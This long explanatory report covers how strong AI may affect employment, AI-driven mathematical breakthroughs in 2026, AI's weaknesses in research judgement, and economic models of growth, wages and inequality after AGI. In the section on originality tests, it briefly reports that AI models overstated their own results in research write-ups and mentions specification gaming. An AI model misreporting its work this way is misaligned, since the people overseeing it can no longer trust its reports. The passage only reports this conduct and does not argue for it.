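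But a rule requiring a person to sign off on work protects only the signer's job. A partner who once reviewed the work of ten junior accountants could review AI's work instead, and the firm would no longer need the ten. Over time the firm might also run short of partners, since junior accountants learn the trade by doing the work that AI would take. Legislators can also change the rules, and they will face pressure to do so if AI makes fewer mistakes than professionals.

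Customers also prefer people for some services. Fans still pay to watch human chess players, although any phone can beat them, and many patients and parents will want a human nurse or teacher. This preference does not depend on what machines can do, so it could last indefinitely. It is hard to say how many jobs it would protect, because it supports a job only if customers will keep paying for a person when the alternative is much cheaper. Convenience can also outweigh it, as when many people who liked dealing with a bank clerk switched to a machine that was faster and open all night.

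Physical work would protect far more jobs. Axios puts core white-collar industries at 34 million jobs, about 22% of the total. Many jobs in other industries also involve much desk work, such as school administration, but nursing, cooking, building and repairing all require physical work. Earlier evidence on robots suggests that machines will take years to match people at such work even after AI can do most office jobs.

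However, general AI models are quickly learning to control robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which tests models with a simulated two-arm robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says the model improved even at robot tasks it had never trained on. Simulated robots don't wear out, drop expensive parts or injure anyone, so this is better evidence about controlling robots than about replacing plumbers. Building millions of robots would still take factories, materials and time.

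### What would outlast strong AGI

Some of these protections exist only because there are things AI can't yet do, so they disappear when strong AGI arrives. Others depend on laws, tastes or physical equipment, which a better AI model does not change by itself.

| Reason to keep employing people | After strong AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| AI fails at messy work | Ends by definition for nearly all cognitive work |
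| Jobs contain many tasks | Remains for physical tasks and those where customers want a person |
| Companies adopt slowly | Remains for some years, but AI can speed up adoption |
| Someone must be accountable | Remains until the rules change, but may need few people |
| Customers prefer people | Could last indefinitely, for an unknown number of jobs |
| Machines are poor at physical work | Remains until robots are good, cheap and numerous |

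Strong AGI would therefore remove the most common reason given today for continued human employment, which is that AI makes too many mistakes to work alone. The other reasons could keep many people employed for the first few years, especially in physical jobs. They would be less help to a 22-year-old looking for a first office job, because a company can stop hiring long before it works out how to replace its existing staff.

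The Metaculus forecast for five years after AGI implies the loss of about a third of American jobs, or roughly 53 million. Core white-collar industries employ only 34 million people. Even if all those jobs disappeared, other industries would have to lose another 19 million to match the forecast, unless the population or the number of retirees changed a great deal. A fall that large within five years would require AI to take over much of the desk work in hospitals, schools, shops and government as well, or robots to spread quickly. Slow adoption and the shortage of robots make such a fall less likely after a slow takeoff than after a fast one.

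## The mathematical discoveries of 2026 and who will do science

In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades and, in one case, for 167 years. These results bear on whether AI will be able to make discoveries without human direction after strong AGI, and whether people will go on making discoveries of their own. The two questions are separate. AI might need a person to choose every problem and still solve each one before any human could, or it might run its own research while people carry on with theirs, just as people still play chess although computers play it better.

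### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced the first of the year's famous results, an internal model's disproof of this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

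OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. Staff gave it a collection of Erdős's problems as a test, and it found this proof by itself. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

The proof extends Erdős's own method, which starts from a square grid. In a grid with points one step apart, each point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 points at distance exactly 1, compared with four in an ordinary grid.

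The number 65 works well because of its prime factors. We can treat the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, called Gaussian integers, 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from zero. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime that splits like this doubles the number of choices.

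| Squared distance | Prime factors | Neighbours of each point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

But the primes keep getting bigger, and the grid has to be wide enough to contain the distance, so the number of points must grow about 13-fold for one doubling of the neighbours, 17-fold for the next and 29-fold for the one after. Because each doubling requires multiplying the points by a larger factor than the last, the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

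The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems called number fields. Their members can still be complex numbers, and therefore points in the plane. In a large field a single prime can split into many factors instead of two, so the choices keep doubling without bigger primes. This helps only if the fields can grow without their members becoming too thinly spread. Number theorists could already guarantee an endless supply of suitable fields, using infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Each doubling then requires multiplying the number of points by the same factor, which gives a fixed power of n. With δ at 0.014, that factor is about 3 × 10²¹, so the new arrangement overtakes the old grid only for extremely large numbers of points.

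None of these tools was new, but hardly anyone had expected them to matter for a question about distances in the plane. Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote the companion paper, asked whether the proof had improved people's understanding of geometry and answered with "a moderated yes".

### The Navier–Stokes equations

By August, AI was solving open problems cheaply. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in model use. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

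The next famous result was much more expensive. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves that a flow can break down if a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The solution is a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. This settles the problem because the official wording accepts an example with a smooth force.

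A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks whether each step follows from the axioms of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

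People steered this work more than they had in May. OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After about 100 agents solved a similar problem about frictionless fluids, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. They also used AI to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

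Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had also done much of the groundwork. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they built a flow from infinitely many layers that are each well behaved but break down when combined. Their method needed a force that was not smooth, and OpenAI's agents removed that flaw. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also treats the result as the joint work of mathematicians and AI.

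### The Riemann hypothesis

In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, followed six weeks later. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Under the hypothesis, every zero lies on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

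AI produced partial results before the full proof. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a way to show that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous proven minimum of 41.6%. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

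Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof on 20 November after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude developed much of the argument. For example, the argument uses a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). By the end, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admitted he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

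The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day:

1. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, to make sure it meant what Riemann meant.
2. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same file of raw proof steps.
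3. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and not something similar but easier.
4. Several proof checkers went through the raw steps. Two of these checkers come with their own mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false argument.

The third step matters because a program can correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem.

The result came much sooner than experts expected. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof, and that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

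Three Millennium problems and half of a fourth remain open. *Quand l’intelligence artificielle s'attaque aux sept énigmes mathématiques du millénaire* (Bellal, 2026) lists them as P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem. OpenAI announced a solution to the other half of Yang–Mills in October. Grigori Perelman had solved the Poincaré conjecture without AI by 2003.

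### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results that an internal Claude model found. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards rely on lattice problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. The main paper gives a quantum method that solves some of these problems faster than any other known method when the lattices have extra algebraic structure and are large enough.

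The size of a lattice problem depends partly on a number n. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the new running time as roughly n raised to a multiple of log n. Suppose an older attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n^(log₂ n) steps. Doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 would square the number of steps in the old attack but multiply the number in the new one by only about two million.

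The true running time includes much larger factors that this example leaves out. CIRG, a panel of independent cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the weakest versions of the current standards. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength in another way, so the advantage for large n doesn't apply to them directly. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried and failed to turn the method into a practical attack. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in lattices without the extra structure.

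Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* notes that Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean, which establishes that the mathematics is right. People still had to decide what the result meant for banks and governments. Anthropic gave several of the cryptographers two weeks to study the findings before publication, and the panel advised everyone to keep adopting the new standards. Its members relied partly on AI for this judgement, using it to help estimate the resources the attack would need.

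### How much direction the AI needed

These results show that AI can find a major proof unaided once somebody gives it the question. In May, people did nothing between posing the problem and reading the answer. They helped more with the two Millennium problems, but both were much harder.

There is far less evidence that AI can choose good questions. Erdős, Riemann and the Clay Mathematics Institute had already picked out the important problems. The best evidence that AI can do this is Claude's August result on the zeros, a valuable finding that nobody had asked for. But an Anthropic employee had set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis.

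Companies also have more reason to announce successes than failures. In September OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and published a solution to one. It moved agents off the other problems partway through, so one solution isn't a fair measure of their success rate, but it shows that a famous proof may be one success among several attempts.

### Tests of originality and judgement

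Epoch AI has tested these abilities more directly in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still did not fully solve the task, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation for the models' shortfall.

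Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers (test described in MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). The agents had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing power and no human help. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original researchers scored the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, failed to abandon approaches that weren't working, and responded unimaginatively when they found a flaw in the research design.

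Another test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), looks at judgement alone by asking models which of two AI safety proposals is better. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck alone can easily move a score by five points, so the rerun doesn't prove that judgement is getting worse. But models improved greatly at mathematics over the same months, and there is no sign of a similar improvement in judgement.

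AI did much better when it had a clear target. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents came up with these methods themselves, which is evidence of originality. But people had already defined each failure and how to measure it, so an agent could try an idea, see the score and try again.

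Newer models are also more inventive on this kind of task. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition program as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings in an existing program, such as the length of training, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas.

The two sets of results are compatible. AI can often find a new method when a numerical score shows whether the method works, but it is much weaker at judging whether a project is worth doing or a result is worth publishing. That weakness is a bigger obstacle to replacing scientists altogether than to speeding up an AI company's own research, where staff already set the targets.

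### Why other sciences may be slower

Mathematicians can now check a proof in hours, but a new theory about the physical world may take decades to confirm, and for part of that time it can look worse than the theory it replaces. In *Terence Tao*, Patel discusses the best-known example, the discovery that the planets go round the Sun. Copernicus had the right basic idea but assumed that the orbits were circles, and his model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old Earth-centred one. An AI trained to prefer accurate predictions would have rejected his model.

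Tao uses the story of Johannes Kepler to show that a discovery can require much more than a hypothesis. Kepler first believed that the gaps between the planets' orbits matched the five regular solids, such as the cube. He tested this against the observations of Tycho Brahe, who had spent decades measuring the planets' positions ten times more precisely than anyone before him. The theory was off by about 10%. After years of further work, Kepler found that the orbits are ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained why decades later. Tao points out that people celebrate the moment of inspiration, but science also needs someone to choose a fruitful problem, collect data, test the idea and explain it. He doubts that a lack of hypotheses is still what holds science back.

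Patel draws a more hopeful lesson from Kepler, who tried many odd ideas, some about musical harmony, and used Brahe's data to find which ones worked. AI could do the same much faster with any large, reliable dataset, such as those that already exist in genetics and astronomy. This is a good argument for rapid progress in fields that have the measurements, but other fields would still have to collect them, which took Brahe decades.

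Suppose a medical project takes ten years, two for thinking and analysis and eight for laboratory work and trials. If AI does the thinking instantly, the project still takes eight years. If AI also chooses experiments so well that half as many are enough, it takes four. Four of the six years saved come from choosing experiments well, which is where AI's record is weakest. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI will compress decades of biological progress into a few years depends heavily on needing fewer experiments.

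AI is starting to learn the judgement that experiments require. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent must work out the properties of an unknown material. The agent gets a computer simulation of heat flowing through the sample and the results of one experiment, and can design four more. Sometimes the simulation leaves out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides, and nobody tells the agent. At their default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably with this. Scientists need to notice when a model they trust is wrong, though in this test the agent could find out with a few quick measurements.

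AI's progress is uneven even within mathematics. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, told Patel that by 2024 AI could solve an olympiad geometry problem in 19 seconds but still struggled with more playful puzzles about counting and arrangement. He also distinguishes between connecting two existing areas of mathematics and building a new one. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a connection between elliptic curves and modular forms, and mathematicians had to develop both theories before anyone could ask how they were connected.

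The unit distance proof connected existing areas of mathematics, and the Navier–Stokes proof completed work that two people had begun. The Riemann proof might contain new concepts, but nobody understands its 17 million lines well enough to know. If it does, it will be the best evidence so far that AI can create the concepts a science needs, not just use existing ones.

### What would be left for human scientists

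Of all the parts of science, AI is worst today at choosing questions, so people will probably keep doing that until strong AGI is close. In June, Tao described a future of "big mathematics" in which people do the creative parts of large projects and AI does most of the technical work (quoted in Willison, 2026). Alpöge and Claude worked much like this, except that Claude's share also became creative towards the end.

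By definition, strong AGI would choose research questions at least as well as a capable scientist. People could still decide which diseases to study first, or how much to spend on telescopes, because those choices depend on what people want. But making those choices requires committees and voters more than a large number of researchers.

Experiments would need people for longer. Someone has to prepare samples, repair equipment and look after patients in trials until robots can do it reliably and cheaply. Some experiments would still be slow even then, since a five-year study of ageing takes five years whoever runs it. But slow steps don't necessarily need people, since a robot can wait for cells to grow. If AI designs the experiments, a laboratory may need more technicians and fewer professors.

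Judging results already takes up more of mathematicians' time. They have to check that a computer-checked theorem matches its title, and then work out why it is true. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute expects that reaching a "rigorous human understanding" of the Riemann proof will be arduous. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute's rules require at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize.

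AI could shorten this work too, by finding simpler proofs and explaining them. But it can't understand the proofs for people, so this role could last as long as anyone values it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* sets out the values of human mathematical research and asks mathematicians to consider whether preserving them may be worth a delay in results. Bachman's reply, *The Leiden Declaration*, asks what happens if the shortest proof of an important theorem is ten billion lines long. Mathematicians would then have to choose between a result they can't follow and no result, though engineers and doctors would probably take the result.

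Whether people keep making their own discoveries depends partly on whether AI makes them first. Alessandro Maria Masullo spent nearly 12 years on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without using AI. His incomplete 900-page draft became public within hours of Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians are still working through it. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considers the draft credible and criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). If Masullo's proof holds up, it will not have been the first, but it will show that a person could still solve the most famous problem in mathematics in 2026, and people may well learn more from it.

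For a while, people might expect to be first to solve problems too obscure for an AI company to spend millions of dollars on. That probably won't last, since the August results cost about $200 each, far less than a researcher earns in a week. People should keep making discoveries for longer in fields that depend on new observations. A biologist in a rainforest, for example, can find something that is in no data set. In mathematics, a doctorate takes several years, and a supervisor already has to find a problem that AI won't solve before the student does.

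## Economic models of growth and wages after AGI

In economists' models of advanced AI, annual growth ranges from barely above its usual 2% or 3% to more than 30%, a rate at which the world economy doubles in under three years instead of the 23 it takes at 3%. Wages soar in some models and collapse in others. Most of these models describe production in the same way, and their results differ largely because the economists chose different values for a few inputs.

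### The task model

In the task model, producing anything takes many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply. A restaurant, for instance, needs someone to cook, serve, clean and do the accounts. If software does the accounts instantly and for free, the restaurant saves a bookkeeper's salary, but it can't serve many more meals because it has no more cooks. Cooking is a "weak link", a task that limits total output however well the others go.

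The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Below one, every task is essential. At one half, the arithmetic is simple. If output today is 1, then after automation

output = 1 / (s/A + 1 − s)

Here s is the share of tasks that machines take over, and A is how many times as much of those tasks they get done. (Strictly, s counts tasks by how much the economy spends on them, so software, at about 2% of American GDP, counts for 2%.)

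| Share of tasks automated | Output if A = 10 | Output if A = 1,000 | Output as A grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

As A grows, s/A approaches zero and output approaches 1/(1 − s). Automating half of all tasks can therefore at most double output, and automating 95% can at most multiply it by twenty, however productive the machines are. At 100%, no weak links remain, so output equals A and can keep growing as long as the machines improve or multiply.

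The one-third row is the closest to strong AGI without robots. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that cognitive labour receives about a third of GDP. Doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by at most 50%. Spread over five years, that is about 8% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country, but growth from this source would then stop.

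That ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, at which output would rise by less than a fifth, whereas at 0.75 it would more than triple. They infer the low value from evidence on how well capital replaces labour, but published estimates for tasks and occupations range from below one to above one, and nobody has measured the elasticity for an economy full of AI.

The formula also treats everyone who loses a task as idle. Suppose instead that people did every task at first, and those displaced by machines could all do the remaining tasks equally well. If half the tasks were automated, twice as many people would work on the other half, and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. At 95% automation, it would rise from 20 to 400. In the strong AGI case, where machines already do some of the work, moving every office worker into physical jobs would raise the ceiling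 from 1.5 to 2. Few accountants could become electricians quickly, so the actual ceiling would probably be between 1.5 and 2.

### Slow growth or explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to explain why past automation has not made growth explode. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated in the United States after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Automating a task raises productivity because machines improve faster than people, but the tasks that people still do limit overall growth.

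Jones and Tonetti then project this process forward in two versions. If AI continues the historical pattern, American growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the second version becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Since infinite income is impossible, something outside the model would have to stop the growth. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve.

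One weakness of the historical estimate, which they acknowledge, is that they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the tool overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The slow version also has little bearing on a world with strong AGI. Its growth path is the same for the next 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task, so we can't use past growth to tell which future we are heading for. Anyone who expects strong AGI by 2030 already expects a break with the historical pattern. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to the projections for this reason, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner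 than Jones and Tonetti allow. Weak links are a stronger argument about how much AGI could raise output before robots arrive than about when AGI will arrive. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) also uses weak links to argue that a misused AI could do great harm long before AI brings great wealth, because damage to a single link can cause large losses.

Epoch AI built the best-known model with explosive growth, usually defined as more than 30% a year. *GATE* (2025) runs in a loop:

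1. Investors pay for chips and research, which raise effective compute (computing power times software efficiency).
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and run more "digital workers" on each.
3. The extra workers raise output, and the economy invests part of it in more chips and research.

People take about twenty years to raise and train, while a company can add digital workers as fast as it can buy chips, so the workforce stops limiting growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do between 50% and 70%.

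These results are compatible with the formula, under which automating 30% of tasks raises output by at most 43%, because a 43% rise over two years is growth of about 20% a year. Growth can be explosive for a while and still run into a ceiling, and in GATE the ceiling keeps rising as AI learns more tasks, workers move and investment grows. GATE's standard settings also imply an elasticity of about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's.

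Potlogea and Ho themselves don't believe the early dates. With its standard settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027 and that the optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion. They added three frictions: companies that capture little of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who never change tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. The frictions don't include the need for robots, which would slow growth further. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* explains that the model lets AI without a body replace human labour in every task, although much of that work would need robots. GATE is therefore useful for exploring what full automation could do, but it is a poor guide to the first few years after strong AGI.

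Other estimates fall between the extremes. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. RAND estimated that growth would be 3.8 percentage points a year higher on average if AI could replace people completely than if it only assisted them. RAND calls this an upper bound because it assumes that the AI is safe and that companies deploy it successfully.

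### Wages that rise and then collapse

Faster growth does not guarantee higher pay. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Korinek and Suh find that wages can collapse before machines take over every task. At first, automation helps workers because it makes the economy more productive while labor remains scarce in the tasks that still need people. Later, so many displaced workers crowd into the few remaining tasks that labor is no longer scarce, and wages fall.

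With their starting values, the turning point comes when machines can do about 82% of tasks. The model economy has 4.6 units of machinery for every unit of labour, and a unit of either gets the same amount done on a task that both can do. At 82%, spreading the machinery over the tasks machines can do and the people over the other 18% gives every task the same amount of work, about 5.6 units. Beyond that point, there are more people than the remaining tasks need, so some have to compete directly with machines. Everyone's wage then falls to what a unit of machinery earns, which with these inputs is a little over a third of the starting wage.

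More machinery postpones the collapse. With 19 units of it per unit of labour, the turning point would move to 95%. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly before they collapse. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In a third scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse there too, but recover from around the ninth year, once investment has made labour scarce relative to machinery again. This scenario may best match a world where strong AGI arrives well before good robots.

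After the collapse, output grows at 18% a year. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year. The model subtracts 10 cents to replace worn-out machines and 4 cents because people prefer money sooner, then halves the remaining 36 cents because people don't like to put off too much of their spending. If a dollar of machinery produced 30 cents instead, growth would be 8%.

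Workers could still do well if AI also speeds up research. When Korinek and Suh add this to their model, technology raises what both machines and people can produce, and wages eventually rise very fast even though workers receive a shrinking share of income. But if an essential resource such as land or minerals is fixed in supply and receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years, even at today's slow pace of automation.

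A newer model covers only the years to 2030, which makes it easier to compare with AGI forecasts. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September as *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The paper assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios.

| United States at the start of 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
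|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of all income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and builders and nurses' aides gain because their work has become the bottleneck in production. The economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI. Income from capital is 81% higher, but workers' total pay is only 0.5% higher.

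Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which could take those gains from manual workers. They also leave out some of the ways automation and research speed each other up, so growth could be higher. On the other hand, they don't model what happens to businesses when millions of unemployed people spend less. Charles Jones worked on both this model and the slow projection to 2075. He can get 2.5% or 15% growth by changing the assumed pace of automation, without changing his basic view of how an economy works.

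### Comparative advantage

There is an old argument that people will always have work. David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist, showed that two countries can both gain from trade, even if one is better at making everything, when each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss how this applies to AI. Computing power is limited, so an AI that does one task has to leave another undone, and it may be worth paying a person to do the less valuable one.

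Suppose an AI on one chip can draft 100 contracts or translate 20 documents a day, while a person can draft one contract or translate one document. Although the AI is far better at both, it gives up five contracts for each document it translates, while the person gives up only one. Total output is therefore highest if the person translates and the AI drafts.

The person would therefore have a job, but the AI's cost would limit the pay. No company would pay more for a translation than the AI's translation costs, which is a twentieth of a day on the chip. If the chip rents for $30 a day, the person can earn at most $1.50 a day. If better software doubles the number of documents the AI can translate, the limit falls to 75 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees that a person is worth hiring at some wage, but not that the wage is enough to live on.

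In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo generalizes this limit. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work at a finite cost and that the world's computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, a worker can earn no more in the long run than the cost of the computing that would replace them.

Restrepo also explains why people would not keep the most important work to themselves. Suppose AI left all food production to people and did everything else. As computing power grew, the economy would have ever more of everything except food. Food would hold back growth and become very expensive, so it would be worthwhile to use computers to produce it too. Even in Ricardo's theory of trade, a very large partner can produce both goods instead of specialising, and set the price that the small partner receives. In Restrepo's model, people may keep some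 tasks to themselves, but only ones the economy can grow without, such as arts and crafts or hospitality.

Restrepo is more optimistic about pay than the translation example would imply. He expects average wages to end up higher than before AGI, because replacing a person could take a lot of computing that would have other valuable uses. If the chip in the example earned $3,000 a day, the translator could earn up to $150. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker also earns what the competing machinery earns after the collapse, but their numbers put that amount far below today's wage. The models differ in how expensive the replacement is, and nobody knows that yet for most jobs. The limit on a worker's pay falls as AI gets cheaper and rises with demand for chips.

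The value of a wage also depends on prices. Legal advice, software and entertainment might become almost free, so even a small wage would buy a lot of them. But food and housing require land and energy, which data centres and solar farms would also need. A worker could therefore afford more services and still struggle to pay rent.

Customers' preference for human workers is the main exception to the limit. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that society chooses to keep human, such as priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, human labor would stay scarce and wages could keep rising even after machines were able to do everything. Restrepo doubts that the preference would last if machines provided much better service. A parent who values a doctor's human touch might still take a sick child to an AI that was better at diagnosis.

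### Income for the owners of capital

If people are paid no more than machines would cost for the same work, and the number of machines keeps growing, workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. For example, if computers do nine times as much work as all people together, and that work is valued at the same rate, workers receive a tenth of the income. Workers could still earn as much as ever, but the owners of chips, robots and land would receive nearly all the rest.

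*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, examines how machines that can run themselves would affect inequality. At present, a company that keeps buying machines runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine earns less and workers become more valuable. This has held capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%. Once machines can run themselves, the shortage of workers no longer limits capital's share, which rises towards 100%.

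Capital is distributed far less equally than wages. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American income scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded shares over 0.9. Trammell and Patel give an example in which full automation might raise the income score to 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income score on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If the rich continued to save more and get better returns than others, the gap would keep widening.

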